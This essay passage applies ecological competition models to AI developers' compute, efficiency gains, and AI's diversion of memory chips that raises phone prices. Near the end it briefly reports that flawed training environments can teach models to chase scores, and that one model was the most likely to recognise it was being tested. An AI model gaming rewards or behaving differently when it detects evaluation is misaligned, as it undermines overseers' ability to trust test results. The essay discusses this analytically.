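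A good coding model can thus increase competition for its own chips by making research on its replacement more worthwhile. The equations have no term for this effect, which in ecology would be like a species that, by eating well, made it easier for a fitter competitor to evolve.

Some models use compute without having outside customers. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's strongest model in November 2026 was one it used only internally. This model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. The internal model's share of compute depends on managers who expect it to speed up their research, and no download count or usage survey would include it.

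### When the supply grows

Gause gave his *Paramecium* a fixed amount of food, but AI developers can buy or rent more chips, partly with money from the users they attract. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute could therefore both grow faster than the world's supply without either company taking chips from the other.

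A developer's compute cannot grow faster than the world total indefinitely. If a developer with 12% of the world's compute tripled its chips every year while the world total doubled, it would have 27% after two years and 91% after five, and in the sixth year it would run out of chips to acquire. Epoch AI expects growth at the leading companies to depend more directly on chip production as their share rises. The equations with fixed capacities should then fit better than they do now.

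Money could also run short first. Leading developers are planning data centres that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

Growth in supply can hide exclusion for a long time. Suppose the capacities of the two models with coefficients of 0.9 start at 100 and 80 and grow by 65% a year, and that each model would grow 2.7-fold a year if it had unlimited room. Model 1's use settles at about half of its growing capacity. That leaves room for model 2, which grows by about 55% a year while it is small. Its use relative to model 1's falls by only 6% a year and takes eleven years to halve. Model 2's developer would see record sales every year despite this relative decline, and might replace the model long before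 the decline mattered.

Competitors in AI also have stranger relations than competitors in ecology. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute that developers use from the compute they own, because some developers rent most of what they use. Google trains its own Gemini models but also sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so it still earns something when a customer there chooses Claude over Gemini.

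### Efficiency and the amount of compute

The equations measure a population's success by the resources it holds, but a model can also succeed by needing fewer of them. Epoch AI defines software progress as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Such a reduction also lets a developer build a more capable model with the chips it already has.

According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in models' capabilities over the past few years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that were the most capable of their time.

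Our World in Data gives an estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest for any model. On Anthropic's index, the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, slightly below Claude Opus 5.5 at 177.4. The comparison is rough because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in the public one, and Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's Claude models without specifying how much compute each used. Outsiders had also overestimated Anthropic's training compute, so the estimate for GPT-6 Astra could be too high. Even if the difference in training compute was close to ninefold, it did not produce an obvious difference in capability.

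Rival companies can often use the same improvements. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about one forty-fourth of the compute needed in 2019 for the same result. Each model used at most 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, so the balance between data and design might differ in large models. The ratio between competitors' capacities determines who is excluded. Anyone could adopt these recipes and texts, so they would raise the capacity of many models at once and leave that ratio about the same, whereas an improvement that one company keeps secret would change it.

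Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled every year. A company with few chips may struggle to discover new efficient methods, even though it can copy existing ones.

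Laws can also favour efficiency by accident. California and New York both use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to help define which models their strictest safety rules cover. A developer that reaches the same capability with less compute may avoid those rules, even if it economised only to save money. Since June, Anthropic has called for a threshold ten times lower. That threshold would also count only training compute, and a model trained with little compute may still need many chips to answer each question.

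### Memory chips and cheap phones

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warned that self-replicating AI would eventually divert resources that people need to survive. AI is already diverting memory chips from other uses, a milder effect that involves no self-replication. According to the market research company IDC, AI orders and supply agreements now account for about half of the available capacity for the two main kinds of memory (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). Memory costs have risen by about 350% since the previous year, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

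IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and by another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. That implies an average of about $455 in 2025, so the price would go up by half in two years.

| Smartphones shipped | 2025 | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Below $200 | 533 million | 180 million |
| $200 and above | 734 million | 773 million |
| Total | 1,267 million | 953 million |

The whole decline in unit sales is in cheap phones, though part of it is probably due to price rises that moved some phones out of the lower category. Phone makers as a group lose less than their customers. IDC expects their total revenue to rise by 1.9% in 2027 despite the fall in unit sales, and Apple and Samsung are gaining share while brands that rely on cheap phones decline. People who can't afford the new prices, many of whom have no computer other than a cheap phone, keep their old phones for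 longer.

To call this competition between AI and humans leaves out most of the transactions.

| Buyer | Purchase | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of AI companies | Subscriptions and paid use | Finished work, advice or entertainment |
| AI developers | Rented or owned computing capacity | Revenue from customers and better models |
| Data-centre owners | Servers, memory and electricity | Rent from developers, or use by their own company |
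| Phone makers | Memory for phones | Profit on each phone |
| Phone buyers | Phones | Communication, banking, work |

Every buyer in this chain is a person or an organisation run by people, and memory makers sell to those who offer the best terms. The same person may pay for a chatbot and put off buying a phone. The conflict is between different human uses of memory, and it favours those with more money. Someone priced out of a phone still loses just as much, and had no part in the contracts that raised the price.

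Unlike food in a test tube, the supply of memory also responds to the shortage. High prices encourage manufacturers to build factories, but these take years to build. IDC expects new capacity to go to AI and other servers first, with relief for phones only in the second half of 2028. Until then, the supply of memory is nearly fixed.

Electricity differs because people mostly compete for it locally. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of every kind used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, but the effect can be much larger in a region with many of them. A data centre that connects to a crowded grid can raise its neighbours' bills, while one that pays for a new power station may leave them no worse off. Unlike phone buyers, households can appeal to a regulator, which can decide who pays for a new connection. If the connection needs $300 million of new power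 lines in an area with a million households, the regulator could charge the data centre's owner, so that the cost falls on the company and its customers, or spread it over the households at $300 each.

### Firms or models as the competitors

In *Darwin in the machine* (2025), Selin Nugen criticises writing that presents AI systems as separate, autonomous beings. Nugen studied evolutionary language in evolutionary computing, artificial life and existential risk research. Writers in these fields sometimes go beyond borrowing ideas from evolution and describe AI as a non-human species under the same pressures as living things. Nugen warns that this takes biological concepts out of context and can mislead the public about both AI and evolution, which affects how people deal with machines. Nugen asks researchers to be clear about the analogy's limits and to work with scholars from other disciplines,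 but does not ask them to give up the analogy.

Such language can hide who made the decisions. In the case of the memory shortage, "AI is taking the world's memory" doesn't identify anyone who could have acted differently. Saying that "data-centre owners have reserved half of the world's memory capacity" identifies the buyers, so a government that wanted to protect supplies for cheap phones would know whom to regulate. Similarly, describing the retirement of Opus 4.5 as a defeat by Opus 5.5 would hide the fact that one company owns both models and set the date.

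Even when we can name the people responsible, they may not be free to choose. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that competition can select among firms even if the people running them don't know what they are doing. In his example, travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Eventually, everyone still driving will be on that road, although no one planned it. In the same way, if companies that train models cheaply and release them early can afford more chips, later models will increasingly come from such companies, whatever their founders intended.

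Kaplan describes one way this could shape the models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan expects companies under such a limit to build smaller models and train them with much more reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of environments for this kind of training, and that a flaw in even one can teach a model to chase scores.

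Anthropic's tests give some support to Kaplan's concern. Four recent Claude models entered the later stages of training at about the same time, and the larger ones behaved better. On a scale where lower scores mean less misbehaviour, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise it was being tested. If the pattern holds, a safety rule could lead every company towards worse-behaved models without anyone wanting that.

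However, selection among firms is probably weaker than in Alchian's example. Epoch AI tracks only five leading developers, and investors can fund an unprofitable company for years, which gives it some freedom to act against its immediate interests. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If Anthropic keeps its customers and its access to chips, other companies will have less reason to say that competition makes such delays impossible. This would be weak evidence, though, because six weeks is short compared with the year or more that Anthropic keeps its models on sale.
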